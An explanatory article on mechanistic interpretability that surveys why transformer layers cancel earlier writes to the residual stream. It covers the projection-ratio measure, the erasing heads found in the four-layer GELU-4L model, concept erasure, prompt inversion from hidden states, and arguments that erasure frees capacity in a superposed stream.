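# Why transformer layers erase information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream

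## The residual stream and what it means to erase something from it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A transformer has a series of layers, and each layer adds its output to a shared running total called the residual stream. Researchers studying the internals of these models have found components whose output is close to the negative of what an earlier component added, which cancels most of the earlier contribution. They call this erasure, or sometimes memory management.

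### One vector with many contributors

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words that may not mean anything on their own. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that the tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, one of Meta's open models, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. This vector, called an embedding, is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each position has its own stream.

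A layer is an attention sublayer followed by an MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron). Each sublayer takes a rescaled copy of the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back:

h_next = h + f(Norm(h))

Here h is the stream and f is the sublayer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) writes a full layer as two such steps, one with attention as f and one with the MLP. Norm is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size before the sublayer reads it. The stream itself keeps its size, so a component reads an old write at a scale that depends on everything else in the stream. This is one obstacle to deleting the write exactly.

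An attention sublayer contains several heads that run in parallel, and only these heads carry information from one token position to another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how they do this. A head multiplies each position's vector by a matrix to get a shorter "value" vector, often 64 or 128 numbers long. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at the current and earlier positions, with weights that come from a separate comparison between positions. It multiplies the average by a second matrix to restore the full width and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP sublayer works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed direction to the stream, scaled by the result.

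After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the normalised stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Much of this research uses the working assumption that a model represents a feature, meaning a property of the text such as being in French, as a direction in the stream. One component writes the feature by adding a vector along that direction, and another reads it by taking the dot product of the stream with the direction. A model can represent more features than the stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), very small networks stored five features in two dimensions, as the corners of a pentagon, when each feature was active rarely enough. This causes interference, in which reading one feature picks up a little of the others. According to *Why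 Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), two features interfere whenever the dot product of their directions is not zero.

Although the residual stream is a sum, adding a vector v to it at one layer does not simply shift the later stream by v. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note for interpretability researchers, explains that every later sublayer then computes its output from the changed input. Removing a vector does not simply subtract it from the later stream either. If a component used a feature before it was erased, the component's output stays in the stream after the original vector is cancelled.

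### How a sum loses something

A layer can delete information from the residual stream only by adding the negative of what was written, because the update rule has no gate that wipes the old stream and no factor below one that shrinks it. Information in a subspace therefore persists, as Elhage and colleagues put it, "unless another layer actively deletes it".

For example, suppose a three-dimensional stream starts at (1, 0, 0). A writer adds (0, 2, 0), which gives (1, 2, 0), and any later sublayer whose weights select the second coordinate now receives a 2. Then an eraser adds (0, −1.8, 0), which gives (1, 0.2, 0) and leaves a tenth of the write.

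Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, turned this into a definition and a measurement. Erasure on their account takes three steps: a component writes, later components read what it wrote, and an erasing component reads it as well and writes out a negative version. To follow a written vector b through the model they use the projection ratio,

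PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

where a is the stream at some later point. In the example the ratio is 0 before the write, 1 just after it and 0.1 after the erasure. With the eraser's own output as a, the ratio is −0.9.

The ratio alone does not establish erasure, because unrelated writes can also change it. If another component adds (0, 1.8, 4), the ratio rises back to 1 although nothing has restored the feature. An unrelated write in the opposite direction would lower the ratio. The definition therefore requires the eraser to *read* the write. If a component's negative output stays the same when researchers remove the write from its input, the component was not erasing that write.

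Some MLP neurons and attention heads seem to erase information from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues noticed MLP neurons whose input and output directions are nearly opposite, so that a neuron subtracts the direction it detects. They also noticed attention heads that attend mainly to their own position and whose combined matrices have large negative eigenvalues, which means the head reads certain directions and writes them back with the sign flipped. They offered these observations only as hints, and added that such neurons and heads may delete information only in some contexts.

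A coarser measure is the cosine similarity between a sublayer's output and the whole stream it is added to. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative value as erasing, a value near zero as writing something new, and a positive value as strengthening what is there. They note that superposition makes the values harder to interpret, and that the measure misses new features when a component erases and writes at once. In the toy stream, for example, the eraser above has a cosine of −0.89 with the stream it acts on. If the eraser also writes (0, 0, 3), the cosine rises to −0.46, even though the eraser removes exactly as much as before.

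### Gone from its direction, linearly unreadable, or unrecoverable

The projection ratio tests whether a vector is gone from its original direction, which is a weak sense of "erased". If the eraser adds (0, −1.8, 1.8) instead, the stream becomes (1, 0.2, 1.8) and the ratio is again 0.1, but the content has moved to the third coordinate, where any component with suitable weights can read it. An attention head may also have copied the content to another token position before the removal. This could happen in real models. Feucht and colleagues review earlier findings that models gather information about a name such as "The Space Needle" at the name's last token. A layer could then clear the earlier positions with little loss of information.

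In a stronger sense, content is erased when no linear map can read it any longer. *LEACE* (2023) makes this exact with linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts the concept better than a constant guess does, under any convex loss. The paper proves that this holds exactly when every class has the same average vector, which is easy to check. A linear classifier's expected loss cannot be lower than it would be if every example sat at its class's average, so when the averages are equal, the classifier cannot beat a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a yes-or-no concept, the LEACE method removes at most one direction, after a rescaling that evens out the variance.

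But the guarantee covers linear readers, and a transformer also has nonlinear ones. Say that examples of one class lie at +1 or −1 along some axis, equally often, and examples of the other class lie at 0. The averages agree and every linear classifier fails, while a couple of MLP neurons could tell the classes apart perfectly. *LEACE* itself applies its eraser afresh at every layer when it cleans a concept out of a whole network. A single application would not stop later sublayers from rebuilding the concept. (LEACE is also a tool that researchers apply from outside. Nobody has claimed that a layer computes it.)

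Feucht and colleagues found a similar loss of readability in ordinary models. They trained linear probes for every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. These are simple classifiers that take the stream at one position and name the token there or a nearby one. The probes kept working on most tokens, but on the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a word split into several tokens, their accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. The drop appeared in 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b answers correctly and in about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia. The researchers interpret it as the model overwriting the individual tokens while it forms a representation of the whole word.

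That may well be right, but a failed probe is weaker evidence than linear guardedness. Each layer and offset had a single probe for every kind of token. If the identity of "astern" at the end of "northeastern" had moved to a direction that other tokens don't use, the probe could miss it. Imbalances in the training data were also checked and do not seem to explain the drop. The later paper *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) makes relocation more plausible. It uses the weights of particular attention heads in Llama-2-7b to transform vectors from the residual stream. With one set of heads, arithmetic on word meanings, such as Athens minus Greece plus China giving Beijing, reaches 80% accuracy, against 47% for the raw vectors. With a different set, arithmetic works on spelling-level information, so that coding minus code plus dance gives dancing.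 Literal token information thus has its own subspace, which a probe trained on all positions together may not find. The result does not show that the information survives at the positions where the earlier probes failed.

### Do hidden states still determine the prompt?

In the strongest sense, information is erased when it is *unrecoverable in principle*, meaning that two different inputs end in the same state and nothing computed from that state can tell them apart. This almost never happens across a whole model, even though normalisation and attention can each map different inputs to the same output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts give different final vectors at the last token with probability one.

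The proof relies on smooth activation functions such as GELU, which make the squared distance between two fixed prompts' final vectors a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. At least one hand-built setting of the weights gives the two prompts different final vectors, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Random initialisation therefore avoids the zero-distance set with probability one, and a finite number of gradient descent steps cannot concentrate a spread-out distribution of weights on that set. The argument requires a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, and it fails if someone gives two tokens identical embeddings.

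*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains how a transformer can be invertible on token sequences even though some of its parts are not invertible. Token sequences are a sparse, finite subset of the possible input vectors, and the transformer is invertible on that subset but not for arbitrary vectors. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of this result from the hidden state to the model's output probabilities.

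Tests on trained models are consistent with this. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts pairwise, about 5 billion comparisons, and found no two with the same last-token vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, both well above the 0.000001 threshold for a collision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) finds the same growth with depth in Llama-3 and Qwen models and attributes it to the growing size of the stream. After rescaling to correct for this, the separation stays roughly level across layers, with no sign that prompts merge as depth increases.

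The ideal picture holds less well on real computers, which round numbers. Von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest pairs also got closer together as contexts got longer. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) had already shown that certain long sequences that differ only at the end get final vectors too close for floating-point arithmetic to separate.

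The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues recovers the text from the vectors at every position of one layer, trying out tokens from left to right. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds each on average. Recovering the prompt efficiently from the last vector alone remains an open problem, though in theory that vector identifies the prompt. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran a different search on GPT-2's last layer, also with all positions available. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and most of the failures were nearly correct. When they doubled the search steps and tested five times as many candidate tokens, they recovered 97.5% exactly.

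So at ordinary precision, layers hardly ever make information about the prompt unrecoverable. The same holds for any feature a model computes from the prompt, since anyone who has the prompt can compute the feature again. But a difference in the third decimal place satisfies the theorem and may still be of no use to the next sublayer, which has fixed weights and a single pass. The probes that failed on "northeastern" were reading a state that almost certainly still determined the word. Layers can remove *ready access* to information, so that it is no longer where later components read it. The projection ratio measures that loss directly, and linear probes help check whether the information has moved elsewhere.

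### What needs explaining

The first puzzle is why a model would erase a vector that it used parameters and computation to produce. The erasing component uses more of both to cancel the vector, and the stream ends up about where it began along that direction.

The timing of erasure is also puzzling. Suppose the attention sublayer of one layer writes a feature and the attention sublayer of the next layer erases it. Only the MLP sublayer between them and the heads in the erasing sublayer can read the feature. Without the erasure, it would have stayed available through the last layer, which may be dozens of layers later.

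One explanation is that erasure frees capacity, because a feature that is no longer needed still interferes with reading other features. Another is that it removes intermediate results that would distort later layers' computations or the final prediction if they stayed. A more sceptical explanation is that much of what looks like erasure is correction of an earlier estimate, suppression of an overconfident prediction, or dilution, in which later, larger writes outweigh an old one that no component removed.

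## A documented case: one attention head's output removed two layers later

The best-documented example of erasure comes from GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. Janiak and colleagues first described it online in 2023 and published a revised version at an interpretability workshop in November 2024. This is an early result on a tiny model (Llama 2 7B, an open model released in 2023, has 32 layers). It still matters because the researchers showed that the erasing output pointed in the opposite direction to the earlier write, and also tested whether it depended on that write.

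### A write that disappears in one step

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, trained GELU-4L to be easy to study. The model is named after GELU, the activation function in its MLP neurons. It follows GPT-2's design and has eight attention heads per layer and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. Nanda trained it on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code.

Janiak and colleagues ran the model on 300 random samples of its training data, each 1,024 tokens long. To find outputs that do not last, they used the projection ratio to track how much of each head's and each MLP sublayer's output remained in the stream at every later point.

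The most striking result came from L0H2, which is head 2 in layer 0, the first layer (layer and head numbers both start at zero). The table shows what happens to this head's output as it moves through the model, with medians over all samples and positions.

| Sublayer | What happens to L0H2's output | Projection ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 0 | L0H2 writes it | about 1 |
| MLP 0 | it stays in the stream | about 1 |
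| Attention 1 | it stays in the stream | about 1 |
| MLP 1 | it stays in the stream | about 1 |
| Attention 2 | six heads remove most of it | 0.12 |

The ratio after the write is roughly rather than exactly 1 because the other heads in layer 0 write at the same time, and their vectors overlap slightly with L0H2's. The ratio then barely changes until a single sublayer brings it close to zero. Dilution cannot explain this drop, because later components adding large vectors in unrelated directions would have made the stream larger but left its dot product with L0H2's output about the same.

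To find what caused the drop, the researchers compared the output of every component in layers 1 to 3 with L0H2's output. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 (numbers 2 to 7) consistently wrote in the opposite direction. The median ratio for their combined output was −0.907, so together they removed 90.7% of what L0H2 had written.

The removal is far from exact. A quarter of the measurements were below −1.128, where the six heads overshot by about 13% or more. Another quarter were above −0.700, where these heads left at least 30% of the write uncancelled. Janiak and colleagues think most of this variation comes from the position in the text, and less from the choice of text. Layer normalisation would cause some error anyway.

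It is also a little surprising that attention heads can cancel L0H2's output, because a head averages over several positions, while the vector it has to cancel is at the current one. It can still do so if it attends mostly to its own position, or if L0H2 writes nearly the same vector at all the positions it attends to. The paper does not report which of these happens, though the second would fit its findings about L0H2's output, described below.

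### Hiding the write from the erasing heads

Opposite directions alone do not prove that the layer-2 heads are responding to L0H2. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out that an earlier component could cause both the positive and the negative write, with no causal link between the two. They would not count that as erasure. In GELU-4L, an obvious candidate for the common cause is the learned position vector that the model adds to the stream at the start. L0H2 and the layer-2 heads could each be responding to it independently.

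Janiak and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which replaces an internal value during a run to see what changes. They subtracted L0H2's output only from the stream that the layer-2 heads used to compute their value vectors. The heads therefore attended to the same positions as before, and every other component still received L0H2's output.

When the patch hid L0H2's output from the layer 2 heads, the projection ratio after attention 2 was 0.91, compared with 0.12 in the normal run. The median ratios of the six individual heads also moved close to zero. So the heads write the negative of L0H2's output because they read that output, as the definition of erasure requires. The researchers estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this direct path. Part of the rest may come from heads that read what intermediate components had computed from L0H2's output, which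 the patch left in the stream.

The patch here replaces an output with zeros, which is called zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda advise against this method because it can put a model into a state that no real text produces. In particular, it changes the size of the stream, and layer normalisation then rescales everything else. They recommend either replacing the output with one from a different text or restricting the change to a particular path through the model.

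The GELU-4L experiment restricts the change to one path, which limits the damage. Replacing L0H2's output with its output on a different text would probably not have worked, because the head seems to write much the same thing whatever the text is, so the replacement would have restored most of the original vector. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would be a useful extra check. If the six heads went on erasing as usual, rescaling could not be the reason they stopped in the original experiment.

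### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

The study's title refers to direct logit attribution, a common way to estimate how much each component contributes to a prediction. The method relies on the stream being a sum. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model prefers token A to token B. The difference between their logits is

logit(A) − logit(B) = Σᵢ (u_A − u_B) · cᵢ / s

where cᵢ is the output of component i, u_A and u_B are the unembedding vectors of the two tokens, and s is the scale of the final layer normalisation, fixed at its value in that run. (The formula leaves out constant terms.) Each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution. The starting embedding counts as a component too.

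The sum is correct even when there is erasure. But treating a single term as that component's effect on the prediction assumes that the component's output reaches the end of the model intact. If an erasing head later cancels the output, the writer gets a large positive term, the eraser gets a large negative one, and the two have little net effect. A researcher who looked only at the eraser would conclude that it suppresses token A, when it is only undoing an earlier write.

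To see how much this matters for L0H2, Janiak and colleagues took 30 samples of training data and found the model's top two predictions at every position. They then calculated L0H2's contribution and the six erasing heads' contribution to the difference between the two logits. The erasing heads also do other work, so they counted only the part of those heads' output that disappeared when L0H2's write was hidden from them.

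The two contributions had a correlation of −0.702, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancel about 61% of what L0H2 appears to contribute. Perfect erasure would give −1 for both numbers. In their 2023 version, the researchers used the heads' whole output without the isolation step, and the correlation was only −0.159.

The heads remove 91% of the vector but only 61% of its apparent effect on the logits, and these figures can differ because they measure different things. The 91% is a projection ratio, which measures removal only along the direction of the written vector, so an eraser can have a ratio near −1 and still leave parts of the vector untouched. For example, if a writer adds (1, 1) and an eraser adds (−1.8, 0), the projection ratio is −0.9, but any later component that reads the second coordinate still receives the full 1. The 91% therefore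 does not measure how much of the vector's influence on a given later reader is gone. The 61% also leaves out any erasure that does not depend on the direct path.

The researchers also built prompts on which the method gives misleading results. They chose four tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently line up with L0H2's output: "bottom", "State", "Church" and the double underscore that begins many special method names in Python. For each token, they wrote a prompt that it would naturally follow. One prompt was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". GELU-4L correctly predicts "bottom", with "top" in second place and a logit difference of 1.07 between them.

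Direct logit attribution gives L0H2 significant credit for this, but its contribution does not come from detecting the word "top" and inferring the contrast with "bottom". When the researchers fed L0H2 300 different unrelated texts of the same length, its apparent contribution to "bottom" over "top" did not change. The same thing happened on the other three prompts, while the contributions of the other high-scoring heads changed a great deal when they received unrelated text.

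Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions. The prompt test alone does not quite prove this, because a head that gave "bottom" a constant boost on every text would also pass, and that boost would still affect the final logits. The evidence that most of L0H2's boost does not reach the final logits comes from the erasure measurements. Together, the two results make a good case that L0H2's score is misleading, because the score is not a response to the prompt and later heads cancel much of the boost.

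They recommend testing a component on many prompts with different correct answers. A constant boost to "bottom" helps on some prompts and hurts on others, so it tends to average out. They also recommend checking the results with activation patching, which can detect both direct and indirect effects.

### What the head was for, and who could use it

Nobody has established what L0H2 does. Janiak and colleagues thought it resembled a head described in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023), which provides information about position. That head derives position from the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token gets all the weight at position 1, half at position 2 and a hundredth at position 100, so the size of the first token's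 contribution indicates the position.

A positional role would explain why L0H2's output hardly depends on the words and why the strength of the erasure varies with position. It would also make this a slightly unusual example of erasing information, because GELU-4L's starting embeddings already include a position vector. L0H2 would be writing information that the stream already contains in another form, and removing L0H2's version would not necessarily remove the original.

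Four of the seven sublayers after attention 0 could read L0H2's output at full strength: MLP 0, attention 1, MLP 1 and attention 2, which contains the erasing heads and two heads that do not take part in the erasure. The other heads in attention 0 cannot read it because they run in parallel with L0H2. Without the erasure, MLP 2, attention 3, MLP 3 and the unembedding would have received it too. If attention 1 had removed the output instead, only MLP 0 and attention 1 could have read it at full strength.

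The experiments show that L0H2 writes an output, that this output is later removed, and that the write and the removal are linked. They do not show that any sublayer in layer 0 or layer 1 uses the output for anything except erasing it, although the study's definition of erasure includes such a use. One could test for this by hiding L0H2's output from MLP 0, attention 1 and MLP 1 in turn and measuring how much the model's predictions get worse. If they got no worse, it would be hard to say that the head had written something useful.

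The study also does not test whether anything benefits from the space that GELU-4L clears. Janiak and colleagues mention the argument that components compete for limited space in the stream, which would give a model a reason to clear it. Their 2023 version listed a fourth step after the removal, in which later components write different information to the cleared direction, or the unembedding reads it, or both. They left this step to future work, and the 2024 version defines erasure with only the first three.

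The four tokens in the prompts suggest another possible benefit of erasure. L0H2's output points partly towards "bottom" and "State" regardless of the text, so if it reached the unembedding at full strength, it would boost those tokens where they make no sense. Later components could learn to compensate, for example by erasing the vector. The study did not test this either.

### Has anyone found the same thing in larger models?

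Janiak and colleagues stressed that they had examined one head in one model, and that the effect might not generalise. They picked L0H2 because it stood out among the components they scanned, so the case can't be used to estimate how common erasure is. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication in a larger model, using the same measure of how much of a head's output remains and the same test of whether the erasers read that output. There are two partial parallels.

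Rushing and Nanda found MLP neurons that erase the output of earlier components in models as large as Llama-7B. They were studying self-repair, in which later components compensate when a researcher disables an earlier one. Erasure can produce this effect automatically. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of the correct token and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. Disabling the head removes its contribution of 1, but the neuron then no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

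In one experiment, they replaced the output of a head near the end of Pythia-160M, a small open model, with its output on unrelated text. They selected the 2% of tokens on which the last MLP sublayer compensated most, and on each of those tokens they picked the neuron that compensated most. Usually this neuron had been pushing against the correct token, and it pushed less hard once the head's output was gone. In Llama-7B, the top compensating neuron, out of 11,008 in the final MLP sublayer, made up for at least 10% of a late head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. (They had again selected the tokens on which the head had its largest effects.)

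This shows that the causal pattern exists in larger models, but it differs from the GELU-4L case in important ways. In GELU-4L, the same six heads erased L0H2's output across 300 samples, whereas the compensating neurons in Pythia-160M changed from prompt to prompt. No neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the selected tokens. Rushing and Nanda also measured only the effect on the correct token's logit, near the end of the model. A neuron that lowers this logit may be moderating a prediction, which is not obviously the same as removing an intermediate result.

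The second parallel spans much more of the network. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studies massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates of the stream at a few token positions. In seven Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, one or two early sublayers write these values, and one or a few late sublayers add values of similar size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of the 64 sublayers writes them and the 62nd removes them. By the same count used for L0H2, 58 sublayers can read them before they are removed.

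The removal looks very much like the one in GELU-4L, and it occurs in models that people have used, but the content removed is unusual. Sun and colleagues find that massive activations make the affected tokens' representations nearly constant, so that they work rather like extra fixed parameters of the model. L0H2's output also seems to depend very little on the words in the text. In both of the clearest cases of a transformer cancelling its own writes, the write therefore carries little information about what the text says, so these cases don't establish that models treat facts about the text in the same way.

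## First explanation: erasure frees capacity

The oldest explanation for erasure is that the residual stream is too small for everything that components write to it. Elhage and colleagues argued this in 2021 by counting neurons and dimensions. An MLP sublayer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1, and just as many neurons have yet to read from it. Attention heads add to the demand because, in the usual design, the outputs of one layer's heads together have about as many dimensions as the stream.

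Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the token embeddings and the unembedding mostly use a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves most of the dimensions free for communication between layers. They still expected this space to be in very high demand, and suggested that this might be why some neurons and heads seem to perform "memory management".

On this view, erasing a feature that is no longer needed is worthwhile because it would otherwise interfere with every later component that reads the residual stream. A single component can remove the feature for all of them.

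The count of neurons doesn't prove that the stream is crowded, though. Inactive neurons write little or nothing, and *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a theoretical post on how networks could run many small computations at once, says that only about 20% of GPT-2's MLP neurons are active at a time. At that rate the 50-layer model would still have 20 active neurons per dimension at its midpoint, but many neurons can contribute to the same feature, so the number of features may be smaller. Similarly, *The Ball and the Box* (2026) argues that having more features than dimensions doesn't show that a network computes in superposition, because several mechanisms could produce such a network. A better test of the explanation is how much harm a leftover feature does.

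### How much noise stale features add

Suppose that m features are active at one token position, and that each is a vector of length 1 in a random direction in a d-dimensional stream. When a later component reads some other feature, the dot product should be 1 if that feature is present and 0 if it is absent, but each of the m active features adds its own small overlap. The overlap between two random directions is zero on average and has a variance of 1/d. The variances of independent overlaps add up, so the typical error is

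noise ≈ √(m/d)

With 50 active features in 512 dimensions (the width of GELU-4L), the noise is 0.31. If 25 of those features are stale and other components erase them, the noise falls to 0.22.

Reducing the noise from 0.31 to 0.22 makes readers much less likely to detect features that are absent. If a reader counts anything above 0.5 as present, and the noise follows a bell curve, it wrongly detects an absent feature 5.5% of the time with noise of 0.31 and 1.2% of the time with noise of 0.22. If the next layers check for 10,000 absent features, the erasure cuts the number of false detections from about 550 to about 120. Layer normalisation doesn't change this comparison, because it rescales the signal and the noise together.

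The erasure also doesn't have to be very precise. A leftover vector adds noise in proportion to its squared length, so if the erasers leave a tenth of each stale feature behind, the noise is still 0.22. The cancellation in GELU-4L, which left 12% of the head's output along its original direction, would be good enough for this purpose, as long as the erasing heads did not leave much in other directions.

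A model can get some of this benefit without erasing anything, by making its later writes larger. The survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the size of the residual stream grows exponentially through the layers of several models, and that the weights that write to it grow at a similar rate. If the 25 useful features are three times as long as the 25 stale ones, the noise relative to a useful feature is 0.23 without any erasure. But this only helps recently written features. Larger later writes would make an early feature that later layers still need harder to read, whereas erasing stale features makes it easier.

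### Which features are worth erasing

A model can have a huge number of features without crowding the residual stream, because only the active ones add noise. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, cite an earlier count of about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They treat sparsity, meaning that only a small fraction of the features are active at once, as a prerequisite for superposition. Without it, overlapping features would interfere with each other too much.

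Sparsity also weakens the reason to erase. If a stale feature is active on one token in a thousand, erasing it helps on that one token, while the eraser uses up parameters that the model could have spent on something else. For a feature of length a that is present on a fraction p of tokens, the variance it adds to a typical later reading is

p(1 − p)a² / d

The total benefit of erasing a feature also depends on how many later components would otherwise have to read other features despite its interference. All else being equal, a feature present on half of tokens does about 250 times as much damage as one present on one token in a thousand, and a feature whose vector is twice as long does four times as much. So the features most worth erasing are large, common and written early in the model.

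The factor (1 − p) is zero for a feature that is always present. Such a feature shifts every reading by the same amount, so a reader can learn to subtract the shift, though not perfectly, because normalisation rescales it differently on each token. This weakens the explanation for GELU-4L, where the head writes nearly the same vector whatever the text is. Later components could learn to ignore much of that vector, so erasing it would free less capacity than its size suggests.

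There is a little evidence that erasers deal with common features. According to the *Primer*, Gurnee and colleagues found in 2024 that neurons suspected of removing information from the stream are active very often. That would make sense if erasing rare features is not worth the parameters, but these neurons could be doing something else. It is also uncertain how many features are common. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) considered it an open question whether even a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse.

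### Clean-up in the theory of superposition

Most of the theoretical support for this explanation comes from work on networks that compute with superposed features, which is much harder than storing them. Adler and Shavit prove that, for a broad class of logical tasks, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, although the number it can represent grows exponentially with n.

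Hänni and colleagues show where clean-up is needed. Their basic task is to take a set of yes-or-no features and compute, for every pair, whether both are present. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and activates when at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both feature A and feature B gives an estimate of whether both are present. The estimate is slightly wrong because other features in those subsets also affect the neurons, but averaging keeps the error small.

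When a second layer computes with the slightly wrong outputs of the first, the error can grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues solve this by adding an error-correction layer after each computing layer. The added layer outputs the same features it receives, but with less interference. Half of the network's layers therefore only correct errors, which makes the network twice as deep as the circuit it implements.

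*Circuits in Superposition 2* traces the errors in a similar construction, which packs many small circuits into one network. The active circuits leak into the inactive ones, and in the next layer the leaked signal returns to the active circuits as noise. With no suppression, the error would grow at each layer by a factor of about

√(total neurons in all the small circuits / neurons in one layer of the network)

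where the total also counts one layer of each circuit. If the circuits have four times as many neurons as the network, the error doubles at every layer and is about 1,000 times larger after ten. The construction prevents this with ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input. A neuron that serves only inactive circuits receives a negative input, so a small error in that input doesn't change its output.

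These results support the idea that networks need to control interference. They don't show that networks need to erase stale features, because the clean-up in both constructions removes noise and keeps features. An error-correction layer that pushed every feature back to exactly 0 or 1 would keep a stale feature at 1. Neither construction has a residual stream either, so a feature disappears unless the next layer passes it on, and nothing has to erase it. (A footnote to the post says that its results extend to networks with residual streams, with some changes.)

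### Evidence of error correction in trained models

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for this kind of clean-up in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the residual stream vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured how much the stream changed near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect, as expected if the layers in between correct small errors.

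The researchers then compared turns towards a single feature with turns towards a mixture of two. They estimated the feature directions from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". If the later layers responded only to the size of the change, a mixture and a single feature would need the same angle to have a given effect, and a fitted exponent would equal 2. The exponent was about 2 for random directions but about 2.3 for the feature directions, which means the layers were more sensitive to single features than to mixtures.

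This is good evidence that later layers treat some directions differently from others, though the difference is modest. For two equally sensitive features, an exponent of 2.3 means an even mixture of the two has to go roughly 5% further than either feature alone.

The result doesn't show that layers remove features they no longer need. If anything, it suggests that removing them is less useful, because error correction would already reduce the small errors that a stale feature causes in readings of other features. Error correction would not remove the stale feature itself, since it is a real feature at full size.

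It is also unclear how much computation in superposition trained networks do. One small network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found that the network's apparent advantage came from noise in the residual stream that mixed the inputs, and disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), later work did get a network to compute in superposition on this task by training it with a different loss.

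*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds that a prediction in a full-sized language model can depend on a few dozen components. One suggestion for what the others do is that they move information between layers and keep the superposed stream organised. The paper reaches this suggestion by ruling out alternatives, so it is a reasonable guess but not direct evidence of memory management.

### Does anything use the freed space?

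*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) presents the theory closest to actual erasure. It covers looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly, with more passes for longer inputs. Because the weights are the same on every pass, each layer writes to the same coordinates every time, and values left over from one pass would corrupt the next. The block therefore has to reset its intermediate values to zero.

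Their proofs include explicit erasure steps. For example, to check whether two numbers x and y are equal, one layer writes x − y to a temporary coordinate. That layer's MLP reads the difference and writes the answer elsewhere. The next layer adds y − x to the temporary coordinate, which returns it to zero. In a longer construction that divides whole numbers, the last of seven layers clears what the others left behind.

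These constructions also show how much computation erasure can take. Normalisation hides the size of a stored value, so a layer can't always compute from the stream how much to subtract. Where they can, Merrill and Sabharwal store the value as a vector of length 1, so that an MLP sublayer can read the vector and write its negative. Otherwise, they use a copy of the writing layer with all the signs flipped. This copy recomputes the value from the original inputs, so erasing the value takes as much computation as producing it did.

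Erasure is clearly worthwhile in the looped model, because the next pass uses the same coordinates. An ordinary transformer has different weights in every layer, so its layers can write to different places until they run out of room. The construction also gives each value its own coordinates, with no superposition, and the researchers designed its weights by hand. The construction therefore proves that transformers can manage memory this way, but it doesn't show that they learn to do so in training.

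The main objection to the capacity explanation is that freed space only helps if a later component uses it, and the GELU-4L study did not test whether any did. But in a superposed stream, erasing one feature reduces the noise when later components read other features, even if none of them writes to the cleared direction. This makes the explanation harder to refute, because finding no new writes in the cleared directions would not rule it out.

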